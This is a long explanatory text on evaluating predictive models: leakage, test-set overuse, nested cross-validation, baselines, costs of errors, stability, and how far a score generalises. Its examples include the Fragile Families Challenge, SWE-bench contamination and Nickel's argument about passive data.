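A score that seems too good is one warning sign of a leak, and a list of the model's most important variables often shows the cause. The best way to prevent leaks is to fix the moment of prediction in advance and keep only the data that were in the computer system by then. Labels can make information seem to have been available earlier than it was. For example, hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but they add the mark after assigning the codes.

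Sometimes an input variable is part of the outcome's definition. *Label leakage unmasked* describes autism screening models whose inputs include the answers to a questionnaire. The outcome is calculated from those same answers, so the models only have to learn the scoring rule.

### Selecting variables before the split

An analyst with thousands of variables may first pick the few that correlate best with the outcome and then cross-validate a model that uses them. The outcomes of all the test cases have already influenced the choice of variables, even though the cross-validation looks proper.

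Baygin and colleagues give a teaching example with 60 cases, random yes-or-no labels and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The strongest of these variables will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the labels by chance, in the test cases as well as the training cases. Choosing variables on all 60 cases gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while repeating the choice within each training set gives 51.7%, about chance level. Sasse and colleagues mention a study that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans and was retracted because of this kind of leak.

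The remedy is to repeat the selection in every fold, using only that fold's training cases. Different folds may then use different variables, which shows how much the selection depends on the training cases. A simple check is to shuffle the outcomes among the cases and rerun the whole analysis, including the selection. If the score stays well above chance, the procedure leaks. This check won't detect leakage from diagnostic codes assigned after death, because shuffling also breaks their link to the outcome.

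### The count of affected papers

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 earlier reviews from 17 fields, all of which reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its latest update, in May 2024. The entry with the most affected papers is for law, where reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

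These counts don't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only fields where somebody looked for errors and found them. Medicine dominates the list, probably because medical researchers check each other's work more. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total is a vast underestimate. Most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code. The count also depends on how leakage is defined, and Kapoor and Narayanan's definition includes test sets that don't match the population a claim is about.

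Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study examines four papers on predicting civil wars. The papers, all in leading political science journals, had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had reused a data set with values filled in, and the fourth had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. They propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leaks whenever basing a scientific claim on a model's score.

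### One leak at a time in 2,047 data sets

To find out which leaks matter most, Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, deliberately introduced them into 2,047 public data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The typical data set had about 1,900 rows and 18 variables. Roth analysed each one correctly with five-fold cross-validation, then again with the same folds and a single leak, and recorded the change in AUROC. Roth ran 28 such experiments and a further one on data with dates. The data sets were divided into two halves at the start, and the effects found in one half reappeared in the other.

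| Leak | Average rise in AUROC | Data sets with a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling and similar preprocessing on all rows | under 0.005 | – |
| Stopping the training when the test score is best | 0.008 | 76% |
| Copies of test rows making up 10% | 0.013 to 0.026 | – |
| Target encoding on all rows | 0.021 | 80% |
| Reporting the best of 10 model configurations | 0.040 | 92% |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | 0.045 | 92% |

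Changing the seed, the number that starts a random number generator, gives a slightly different model from the same method. Copied rows raised the scores of flexible models most, because these models can memorise single cases. Selecting variables before splitting the data added 0.001 to the score in ordinary data sets, but 0.018 in those with more than one variable for every ten rows. In 14 data sets with real dates, random splits gave scores 0.023 higher on average than splits that kept the rows in time order.

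Roth concludes that textbooks give the most attention to the leak that matters least. That seems right for rescaling. The civil war papers don't contradict it, because their leak involves filling in missing values, which is not among the preprocessing experiments Roth lists. Filling in missing values can carry outcomes into the inputs if the method uses those outcomes.

The two largest figures need more caution, so the ranking of the leaks is more trustworthy than their exact sizes. Part of the 0.040 gain is real, because Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random, and some configurations are better than others. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of that gain at the typical size and only about 10% of a similar gain at 10,000 rows. This estimate assumes that differences between seeds are pure luck, but the gain from seeds falls from 0.059 at 2,000 rows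 to 0.007 at 5,000. If luck shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, as Roth holds, the gain should have fallen only to about 0.037. The larger sizes come from different data sets, which may explain part of the drop. In a separate experiment, ten seeds added just 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression.

The ranking also leaves out leaks that could matter most for the clinic archive. Roth did not test leaks from variables recorded after the outcome, tested leaks from repeated units in only one data set, and used mostly clean benchmark data instead of medical records.

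Roth calculated the usual 95% intervals from the spread of scores across the five cross-validation folds and checked them against a large part of the data kept out of cross-validation. Only 55% of the intervals contained the score from that part. Using the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing it by √5 raised this to about 87%.

### The best of 20 equal models

Choosing on the test set inflates the score even when every candidate is equally good. Suppose the group has 20 models, each with a true error rate of 12%, and tests them all on the same 300 records. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 300), or 1.88 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, the lowest of the 20 scores will lie about 1.87 standard deviations below the true rate on average:

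12 − 1.87 × 1.88 ≈ 8.5%

The winner appears to make 25 or 26 mistakes. On 300 fresh records it would make about 36.

Real models tend to fail on the same difficult patients, so their scores rise and fall together. Let ρ be the correlation between any two scores. A test set with many difficult patients raises all 20 error rates and gives no model an advantage. Only the luck that a model does not share with the others can make it win, and this has a standard deviation of 1.88 × √(1 − ρ). The expected best score is then

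12 − 1.87 × 1.88 × √(1 − ρ)

| Correlation between scores | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 12.0% |

With 100 independent models instead of 20, the best would show about 7.3%. With 1,200 test records instead of 300, the gap for 20 models would be roughly half as large.

Roth also reports a gain of 0.013 from picking the best algorithm, whether from 1, 5 or 11 candidates, and attributes this to correlated errors. Correlation can explain why the gain doesn't grow with more candidates, but part of the 0.013 must have another source, because the gain appears even with one candidate, when there is nothing to pick.

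A group that has already compared its models on the test set can widen the margin of error to account for the comparison. Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 7.8 points for one fixed model. Dividing the permitted chance of failure by 20 gives a margin of 10.6 points that holds for all 20 models at once, including the winner, provided that all 20 existed before anyone saw a test score.

### Nested cross-validation

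A better remedy is to make the choice without the test records. *Nested cross-validation* puts one cross-validation inside another. Stone did the same when he chose α afresh for each value held out. For the archive's 1,200 records and 20 candidate models, the steps are:

1. Divide the records into five outer folds of 240 and set one aside.
2. Divide the other 960 into five inner folds of 192, and cross-validate all 20 candidates on them.
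3. Refit the candidate with the lowest inner error to all 960 records.
4. Predict the 240 records set aside, once, and record the losses.
5. Repeat this for the other four outer folds and average the 1,200 losses.

Every decision that depends on the data, including which variables to use and how to fill in missing values, belongs inside steps 2 and 3. If patients have several records, all of a patient's records must stay in the same fold, in both the inner and outer splits. In the example of 20 equal models, the winner's inner score would still be too low, but its outer score would average about 12%.

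The outer score measures the whole procedure of choosing and fitting, which may pick a different candidate in each outer fold. Sasse and colleagues note that this confuses students, who want to know which candidate is "the model". To get a model to use, the group runs steps 2 and 3 on all 1,200 records. If the five choices are very different, the data aren't enough to tell which candidate is best.

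Nesting requires extra computing. Here the group fits 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 models. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a search over five settings with four values each. Testing all 1,024 combinations with ten outer and five inner folds takes 51,210 fits, while testing 100 random combinations takes 5,010 fits. Nesting adds little if the group fixed everything before seeing the data or if it has a large test set that it will use only once.

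### Wearing out a test set

Many test sets are public, and researchers use them for years, so each new model builds on what they learned from earlier scores. In principle, this can quickly make a test set useless. Suppose someone who knows nothing about 300 patients submits 100 lists of coin-flip predictions and sees each list's score. They reverse every list that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote across the lists for each patient. The vote will be right for about 68% of these patients but will do no better than chance on any others.

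One defence is to reveal less about test results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reviews several ways to do this, including the Ladder, a leaderboard that releases a new score only when it significantly improves on the previous best. This works less well when a benchmark reports many criteria, because there are many ways to be the best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With more criteria, the required size can grow with the square root of that number, so 100 times as many submissions can require a test set ten times as large.

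In practice, repeated testing has inflated scores less than it could in the worst case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a 2019 study of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants saw a public score during the contest and got a final score on separate data. The study found little sign of substantial overfitting.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and chose their settings on either a separate validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the scores on every task, but the rise was often small compared with other sources of noise, such as how the data were split. The ranking of the models barely changed. It is still unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one that was not.

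Researchers disagree about whether repeated testing inflated scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set by the original method, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Roth takes this as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the old scores. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences between the old and new photographs. The models kept their ranking, which fits this second explanation better, since heavy tuning to the old test set should have made accuracy fall more for some models than for others.

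The size of ImageNet's test set and the similarity of the models scored on it help explain why ImageNet has held up. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) calculates that with 50,000 test images, one could score 257,397 models with a true accuracy of 75.6% and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the true accuracy. The number is higher if the models mostly agree with each other. The calculation does not cover models that people design after seeing earlier scores, and a group with only 300 records could not expect the same precision.

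### SWE-bench Verified

A test set can also fail because its answers get into the training data. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, and AI companies widely used it to report progress.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had one model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. This is the duplicate-record leak on a large scale. The problems come from public code, which the companies also train their models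 on, so no later split of the 500 problems can separate training from testing.

Some of the tests were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so further gains may come mainly from having seen the answers. OpenAI found evidence that exposure helps, but did not estimate how many points it had added.

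OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken too. Some tests accept incomplete fixes, which makes scores too high, while others reject correct ones, which makes scores too low. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new problems specifically for testing.

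## Deciding whether a score is good enough

A research group may not know whether a model with a 12% error rate is good enough to use, even if the estimate is free of leaks and comes from the right kind of split. When statisticians discussed Stone's paper, Ole Barndorff-Nielsen of Aarhus University asked whether there were methods for grading a cross-validated error, and what the grades would mean. Stone called the questions pertinent and suggested that Dawid's first results might partly answer them. They don't help much, because Dawid worked out what the score estimates, and a model can be useless even when its error rate is estimated accurately.

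Without a sampling model, analysts can still compare the score with that of a simple rule or the best rule already in use. They can also weigh the errors by their consequences and check how much the results change when they analyse the data in other sensible ways.

### Beating a simple rule

A *baseline* is a simple prediction rule that a model must beat to be of interest. For yes-or-no outcomes it is often the more common answer, and for numbers the mean of the training cases. The model's gain is the share of the baseline's error that it removes:

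1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

In the random split of the archive, the model was wrong for 12% of records and "always no" was wrong for 20%, so the gain is 1 − 12/20 = 0.40. If only 10% of the patients had returned, the same 12% error rate would be worse than that of "always no", and the gain would be −0.20.

The baseline has to face the same test records as the model. Here are the (invented) errors when the group leaves out one clinic at a time:

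| Clinic left out | Model | "Always no" | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 18% | −7 |
| B | 14% | 19% | −5 |
| C | 13% | 19% | −6 |
| D | 19% | 20% | −1 |
| E | 28% | 24% | +4 |
| Mean | 17% | 20% | −3 |

The model makes fewer errors than the baseline in four clinics and more in the fifth. On average it removes only 15% of the baseline's errors, compared with 40% in the random split. More patients return in clinic E, so even "always no" does worse there than elsewhere, but that explains only part of the 28%.

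The model may not really be worse than "always no" at clinic E. The two rules differ only for patients whom the model expects to return. Suppose there are 50 of these among the 240 test records, and the model is right about 20 and wrong about 30. It then makes ten more mistakes than "always no", which raises its error rate by 4.2 percentage points. The formula for sampling without replacement gives this difference a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval from about −1 to +10, so the model might do slightly better than "always no" over all 2,000 records. The group can settle which rule is better by looking up more outcomes at clinic E.

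"Always no" is a weak baseline because it uses nothing the clinic knows about the patient. A fairer baseline would use a few obvious facts, such as whether the patient has returned before. A large social science contest shows how much the choice of baseline can matter.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe a contest they organised in 2017. The data came from a study of thousands of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They later added interviews with teachers and the children, and tests and observations in the home. Other researchers had used the data in more than 750 published articles.

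When the organisers planned the contest, people outside the study could already use the data up to age nine but had not seen the data from age 15. The organisers picked six outcomes at age 15. They gave entrants 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, along with the outcomes for half of the families. They used part of the other half for a public leaderboard and kept the rest for the final scoring.

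In all, 160 teams made valid entries, many using machine-learning methods that are unusual in social science. The organisers scored each set of predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where the sums run over the held-out families, y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the training families. This is the gain over a baseline again, with squared error as the loss. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the training mean for everyone scores 0. The best scores below come from slides published by NICHD (2024), the American government's institute for child health. The last column, calculated from the scores, gives the reduction in the typical error, which is 1 − √(1 − R²).

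| Outcome at age 15 | Best held-out R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Household's material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| Child's grade point average | 0.19 | 10% |
| Child's "grit" (perseverance) | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver's job training | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver's layoff | 0.03 | 2% |

These scores are low, and most of the accuracy they reflect did not require 12,942 variables. The organisers' baseline was an ordinary regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this regression, and many were worse. Anyone who compared the entries only with the training mean would have credited the complex methods with accuracy that four variables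 could achieve.

The ranking of the entries was also fragile. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites a check that used the *bootstrap*. The analyst draws cases at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the old one, so some families appear several times and others not at all. The top entry changed in more than half of these resampled test sets for grade point average, and in nearly a quarter for grit. This shows, without a sampling model, that first place depended on which families happened to be in the test set. The general finding that scores were low is much safer, because all the entries did poorly.

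The entries also made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different sets were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, so averaging the entries brought no substantial improvement. The size of an error depended mostly on the family and little on the method. For example, every team did badly on children with unusually high or low grades.

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). The contest can't distinguish between these explanations, and its six scores can't show whether life outcomes are unpredictable in general.

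### What each mistake costs

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats simple models and human experts in their own setting, and whether the improvement is worth the cost of building, testing and understanding it. Suppose nurses at the five clinics already mark the patients they expect to see again, and are wrong for 13% of them. The model, which is wrong for 12%, would then make three fewer errors in 300 patients. That might not justify the cost of the computer support, even though the model easily beats "always no".

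An error rate also counts every mistake equally, but a clinic rarely considers all mistakes equally bad. Suppose the clinics want to telephone patients who are likely to return. Of the 300 test patients in the random split, 60 returned. The model identified 36 of them, missed 24, and wrongly flagged 12 patients who did not return, for a total of 36 mistakes. The table counts each call to a patient who would not return as 1, and shows the total when each missed patient counts as 2 and as 10.

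| Rule | Error rate | Patients missed | Wasted calls | Cost if a miss = 2 calls | Cost if a miss = 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone nobody | 20% | 60 | 0 | 120 | 600 |
| Follow the model | 12% | 24 | 12 | 60 | 252 |
| Phone everybody | 80% | 0 | 240 | 240 | 240 |

Phoning everybody amounts to predicting that every patient will return, which is wrong for 80% of them. It is still the best rule when a miss is as bad as ten calls. The model loses its advantage over phoning everybody once a miss is worse than 9.5 calls.

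Weighting missed patients more heavily than wasted calls can also reverse the verdict on clinic E. The model made more mistakes there than "always no", but it found 20 patients with 30 wasted calls. It is better than "always no" if missing a patient is worse than one and a half wasted calls. If missing a patient is worse than four wasted calls, phoning everybody at clinic E is better still.

All of these calculations assume that a call helps the patient. To check this, the clinics would have to phone a random selection of patients and see whether fewer of them came back.

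Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, base a cut-off on the harms of each decision. Doctors use CT scans to find serious brain injuries in children who have hit their heads, but the radiation causes an estimated one cancer for every 313 head scans. Rewolinski and Yu therefore recommend a scan whenever the predicted chance of a serious injury is above 1/313, or about 0.3%. This cut-off assumes that a missed injury and a cancer are equally bad. Someone who thinks a missed injury is twice as bad should halve the cut-off to 1/626. Choosing between these cut-offs requires a value judgment that can't be made from the data.

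Freiesleben and Zezulka use the theory of educational testing to set three conditions for basing a decision on a score. The decision rule has to reflect the benefits and harms of acting, treat different groups fairly, and have no worse side effects than the alternatives. The archive's model may fail on fairness, because patients of clinic E bear more of its mistakes. Gelman and O'Rourke make a related comparison with medicines, which regulators approve for particular uses and doctors sometimes prescribe for others. Showing that a model is good enough for choosing whom to phone does not establish that it is good enough for choosing whom to send home.

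### Predictability, computability and stability

Every score also depends on choices that another careful analyst might have made differently. Yu and Kumbier (2019) built a framework of three principles around this problem in *Veridical Data Science* ("veridical" means truthful).

*Predictability* is a check against reality. An analyst should reject or revise a model that can't predict observations it has not seen.

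*Computability* means the analysis has to be feasible. For instance, 1,000 genes form about 166 million possible groups of three, and a biologist who can't examine them all has to restrict the search and record why. Computing power also lets analysts test a method on simulated data that resemble the real data.

*Stability* means that a conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the question, the data cleaning, the data and the method. Yu's rule at the National Academies workshop was to interpret only results that are consistent across methods and perturbations of the data. For example, if three clustering methods sort the same patients into different groups, an analyst should interpret only the groupings that all three produce.

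Stability matters especially for found data. Yu and Kumbier regard the distribution behind a standard error as physical if somebody randomised, and otherwise as "a mental construct" that needs justification. Without that justification, the analyst can still change the analysis and see how much the result changes. They accept the bootstrap as a suitable change when the cases are approximately i.i.d., so it has no special status for found data with no sampling model.

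The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn the question into a prediction task. Choose the loss, the split and the result of interest, and list the alternative methods and versions of the data, with a reason for each.
2. Discard every method whose held-out error is above some threshold, such as an accepted baseline.
3. Calculate the result of interest with each surviving method on each version of the data.
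4. Report the spread, for example from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Yu and Kumbier call this a *perturbation interval*.

If the aim is prediction, the analyst screens the methods by cross-validation in step 2 and does not use the final test data until step 4. Throughout, the analyst keeps a notebook of the code and the reasons for each choice, so that others can dispute them.

Suppose the research group fits three methods to four versions of the archive, which differ in how they fill gaps and handle contradictory entries. It tests the 12 models by leaving out one clinic at a time, and drops two whose mean error is above the baseline's 20%. For one patient, the other ten models estimate the chance of a return at 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 19, 21, 22, 26 and 31%. Without the lowest and highest, the range is 14% to 26%. If the clinic phones everyone above 20%, this patient gets a call under four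 of the ten models. For another patient, all ten estimates might be above 45%, so the decision to call would not depend on the analyst's choices. These ranges have no known probability of containing a patient's true chance, because the ten models are not a random sample.

Bin Yu and Barter's 2024 book, *Veridical Data Science*, widened the framework's idea of predictability into a general reality check that covers analyses with no outcome to predict, according to *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024). For example, an analyst who has sorted patients into groups can check whether the same groups appear among held-out patients or fit what doctors know. The book also introduced perturbation intervals for single predictions of a numerical outcome, like the range for one patient above. Rewolinski and Yu recommend keeping several good models instead of only the best one,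 unless the users need a single rule that is easy to explain.

The best evidence that these choices matter comes from Yu's course at Berkeley. Students there all received the same records of more than 43,000 children with head injuries, the same documentation and the same advice from a doctor. The records had many gaps and contradictions, such as a total consciousness score that did not equal the sum of its parts. Rewolinski and Yu compared the cleaned data of the 19 students who gave permission. Some students had dropped nearly a third of the children, and others had kept less than a fifth of the variables.

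Rewolinski and Yu then applied one published rule for ordering scans to all 19 versions. The false negative rate, which measures missed injuries, ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. Because the rule was the same each time, this more than sevenfold difference came entirely from the cleaning. When they resampled each student's data 100 times with the bootstrap, the rates varied less within any one student's data than between students, so the difference was also larger than chance variation would suggest. A few extreme versions account for part of it, and some of the cleaning choices may have been beginners' mistakes. But an ordinary standard error, calculated from one cleaned data set, would have left out this variation.

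The framework leaves its hardest decision, what counts as a reasonable change, to the analyst. Someone could make a result look stable by listing only mild alternatives, or discredit it by adding a bad one. Yu and Kumbier raise this objection themselves and reply that conventional inference also rests on a judgement, the choice of a probability model, and that their notebook at least records the judgement where others can examine it. The reply is fair, but a documented judgement can still be wrong, and two reviewers may disagree about it with no way to settle the matter.

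The threshold in step 2 is just as open to choice. Yu and Kumbier suggest using an accepted baseline, or keeping either the few best models or all models close to the best. If the research group keeps only the four models within one percentage point of the best, and these give the patient 17, 18, 21 and 22%, the range shrinks from 14–26% to 17–22%, even though the group has learned nothing new about the patient. Yu and Kumbier wrote that the method needed testing well beyond their own case studies, especially by other researchers.

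Stable predictions can also be inaccurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams using many methods made similar but poor predictions. Changing the analysis can show that a result depends on the analyst's choices, but it can't reveal an error shared by every version of the data. In the archive, for example, the clerk's miscoded check-ups would affect all 12 models alike.

### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

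A model can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about why patients return. Suppose doctors at the five clinics order a certain blood test when a patient worries them. Of the 1,200 patients with known outcomes, 300 had the test, and 40% of them returned. Of the other 900, 13% returned. A model that uses the test predicts well at each clinic left out, whichever method the group chooses. But the test doesn't cause patients to return; it helps predict who will because it reflects the doctors' worry, which nobody recorded.

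The group can trust these predictions as long as the doctors keep ordering the test as they do now. If a manager concludes from the model that the test causes returns and bans it to reduce them, just as many patients will return. If the manager instead orders the test for everyone, the model will give every patient a 40% chance of returning, although the true share is still 20%. In both cases the held-out score was correct for the conditions in which the group measured it.

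Yu and Kumbier say that causes produce predictable and stable results under many conditions, but that a predictable and stable result need not reflect a cause. They use their framework to choose which possible causes to test by experiment. They report that in one project on gene regulation, earlier physical experiments had already confirmed 80% of the pairs of interacting molecules their method picked. This is encouraging, but the figure would be more informative if compared with the share of confirmed pairs among those picked by a simpler method.

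Prediction can also fail when the causal account is right. A vaccine given to a random half of the population might cut recipients' risk of a rare disease from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. A large enough trial would establish the effect beyond reasonable doubt. But knowing who had the vaccine would barely help to predict who falls ill, because nearly everyone stays healthy either way. The R² would be about 0.0002, far below the lowest of the six winning scores in the Fragile Families Challenge.

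This bears on what Salganik and colleagues call the understanding/prediction paradox. Hundreds of articles claimed to explain something about these families, yet nobody could use the same data to predict their outcomes well. The researchers offer three possible resolutions. The first is that, if understanding means the ability to predict, social scientists understand little about how these children's lives develop. The second is that understanding can come from description and knowledge of causes, without accurate predictions for individuals. The third is that existing theories are correct but incomplete, because they don't explain why the outcomes are so hard to predict, as theories of the weather explain why forecasts are limited.

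The vaccine shows that the second answer can be right, but that answer works only for articles whose causal claims have separate support, such as an experiment or a natural accident that worked like one. If the only evidence for a claimed cause is its coefficient in a regression that hardly predicts better than the mean, Breiman's objection to the hepatitis regression applies to that claim too.

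## How far the conclusion reaches beyond the data

In the random split of the clinic archive, the model was wrong for about 12% of the records. The research group might summarise this as "the model predicts returns with 88% accuracy". This summary leaves out the patients, places and dates, so readers will assume their own. A manager in another region may think it guarantees the same accuracy for next year's patients, and a journalist may take it as evidence that a computer can tell how ill people are.

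Both readers would be wrong even if the group's calculations were correct. Pescott and colleagues quote the psychologist William Shadish and his co-authors, who called validity "a property of inferences", not of designs or methods. A conclusion drawn from the 12% can therefore be sound when it is about the archive but unsound when it is about the region.

### Four ways to stretch a score

| The score stretches to | What the group might write | Evidence it would need |
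|---|---|---|
| A wider population | "The model is wrong for 12% of patients in the region" | A random draw of clinics, or good reasons to think these five are typical |
| The future | "The model will be wrong for 12% of patients next year" | Scores from several later periods |
| A broader concept | "The model can tell which patients are still ill" | An argument that returning reflects illness, and tests with other measures of illness |
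| Causes | "The blood test brings patients back" | An experiment, or evidence against the other explanations |

Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. If the five clinics randomised their follow-up calls, they could learn whether the calls prevent returns there, but a sixth clinic might still get a different result.

Pescott and colleagues use *generalisability* for extending a result to the population a study targets, and *transportability* for extending it to a different population. Results from randomly chosen clinics in one region could generalise to that region, while applying them abroad would depend on their transportability. The archive has no target population until the group names one, and naming one doesn't make the five clinics typical of it.

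A conclusion can reach beyond the data by replacing what was recorded with a broader concept, such as treating a return to the clinic as a sign of illness. This is easy to miss because the patients can be the same. A patient who dies at home does not return, and one who moves away may go to another clinic, so a model could predict every return in the archive correctly and still be poor at finding patients who are ill.

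### Nickel's argument about passive data

Nickel (2024) argues in *No Free Delivery Service* that, for much of the data people generate, collecting more of the same data is a very inefficient way to support conclusions that reach beyond it.

The argument concerns *passive collection*, Nickel's term for gathering found data from a social system, such as the film ratings that viewers chose to give. In active collection, researchers would draw cases from everything they want to know about. Nickel calls the distribution of the passive data S and the target distribution T. With film ratings, S favours popular films and keen viewers. Nickel takes T to be uniform, so every pairing of a viewer with a film counts equally.

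A *possible world* is a table that gives every viewer's rating of every film, matches the recorded ratings, and fits the researcher's assumptions. Nickel's main assumption limits the table's *rank*, which measures how complicated tastes are. In a table of rank 1, each rating is a number for the viewer times a number for the film. In a table of rank 2, each rating is the sum of two such products, perhaps one for action and one for romance.

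Suppose Ana gives film X two stars and film Y four, while Ben gives X one star and hasn't seen Y. If the table of ratings has rank 1, Ben's ratings are half of Ana's, so he would give Y two stars. If it can have rank 2, any rating for Y fits, and we can't tell from the three recorded ratings whether a model that predicts one star for Y is better than one that predicts five. In general, the recorded ratings can determine a table of rank k only if each viewer and each film has at least k of them.

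Nickel calls a setting *test-valid*, for a margin ε and a failure probability δ, if at least one model h satisfies

P(|θ − L(f, h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is any score calculated from the data, and L(f, h) is the true average loss of the model h over the target if f is the real world. The probability is taken over the possible worlds. The definition therefore requires the score to be close to the true loss in most of the worlds consistent with the data, and a single model is enough to meet it.

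Nickel then proves that the probability is zero for every model and every ε if any viewer or film has fewer than k ratings and all possible worlds are equally probable. Reweighting the ratings to correct for popularity doesn't help, because it can't add ratings that nobody gave.

The last step uses the fact that a few viewers rate a great many films and most rate few. Nickel assumes a power law, in which the share of viewers with more than k ratings falls roughly as k^(−α). The expected number of viewers for whom test validity can hold is then at most

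n · u(k) · k^(−α)

where n is the number of viewers and u(k) changes only slowly with k. In the simplest case everybody has at least m ratings, and the share is (m/k)^α. Nickel gives an example with α = 2.38 and m = 8, chosen to match a well-known set of book ratings called Book-Crossing.

| Rank of the table | Largest share of readers for whom a test can be valid |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
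| 20 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

These shares are upper limits, because a reader's k ratings must also be of books that have enough ratings themselves.

Nickel also calculates how much passive data would fill the gaps. In an example with ten million items, a typical item would appear only once in 2 × 10²¹ draws. This figure looks far too high, because Nickel applies the power law to an item's place in a list, whereas the theorem applies it to the number of observations per item. If every item in the example has at least five observations, the average is 8.3, and even the rarest item should appear about once in 17 million draws. Nickel's calculation that more than 9.9 million of the items would have fewer than 100 observations is sounder, and it implies that filling the gaps by hand would take a huge amount of work.

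### One hundred versions of MovieLens

Nickel illustrated the problem with MovieLens 100k, a set of film ratings that researchers have long used to compare recommendation methods. Nickel fitted 100 tables of rank 50 to these ratings. Each table matched the recorded ratings almost perfectly, and the fitting procedure pushed each new table as far as possible from the earlier ones. Nickel then compared the tables on the missing ratings.

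For half of these missing ratings, the largest disagreement among the tables was more than 77% of the maximum possible, or about three stars on a scale from one to five. Between any two tables, the median disagreement was 23% to 49% of the maximum, or roughly one to two stars. Yet all 100 tables would get nearly perfect scores on any part of the recorded data.

The problem affects some groups of viewers more than others. At rank 60, a test could be valid for 67% of the technicians in the data but only 14% of the homemakers. Some occupations have very few members in this data set, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that a valid test is less often possible for viewers with few ratings.

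### What a critic can reject

The uniform target is the easiest assumption to attack. A film service doesn't need to know what Ben thinks of every film. If it only needs to predict ratings of the films people choose for themselves, T equals S and an ordinary held-out test works. Nickel accepts that valid inferences about S are possible. But a recommender is supposed to suggest films that viewers would not have found, so its target probably lies between S and the uniform distribution.

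Nickel applies the same theorem to question answering by language models, treating knowledge as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. A uniform target is even less plausible there, because most possible triples, such as "Paris, is married to, oxygen", are of no interest to anyone.

A critic can also reject the assumption that all possible worlds are equally probable. No uniform distribution exists over tables whose ratings can be arbitrarily large, so the proof uses larger and larger regions, and the probability that a score's error is below ε falls to zero as the region grows. Real ratings stop at five stars, so a score can't be wrong by more than four stars, and the probability can't be zero for every ε. The MovieLens experiment kept ratings within the scale, which makes it better evidence than the proof. But the experiment searched for tables that disagree, so it shows what the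 data fail to rule out, not how probable a large disagreement is.

The result also depends heavily on the rank, which is unknown. In the Book-Crossing example, a rank of 8 causes no problem, but a rank of 20 rules out valid tests for nearly nine in ten readers. Information about genres or directors could link a film few people have rated to films many have rated. Nickel objects to using such information because a test can't check the assumptions it depends on. That is true, but those assumptions can have support from outside the test, as when Deming's railway engineers relied on their knowledge of ore trains.

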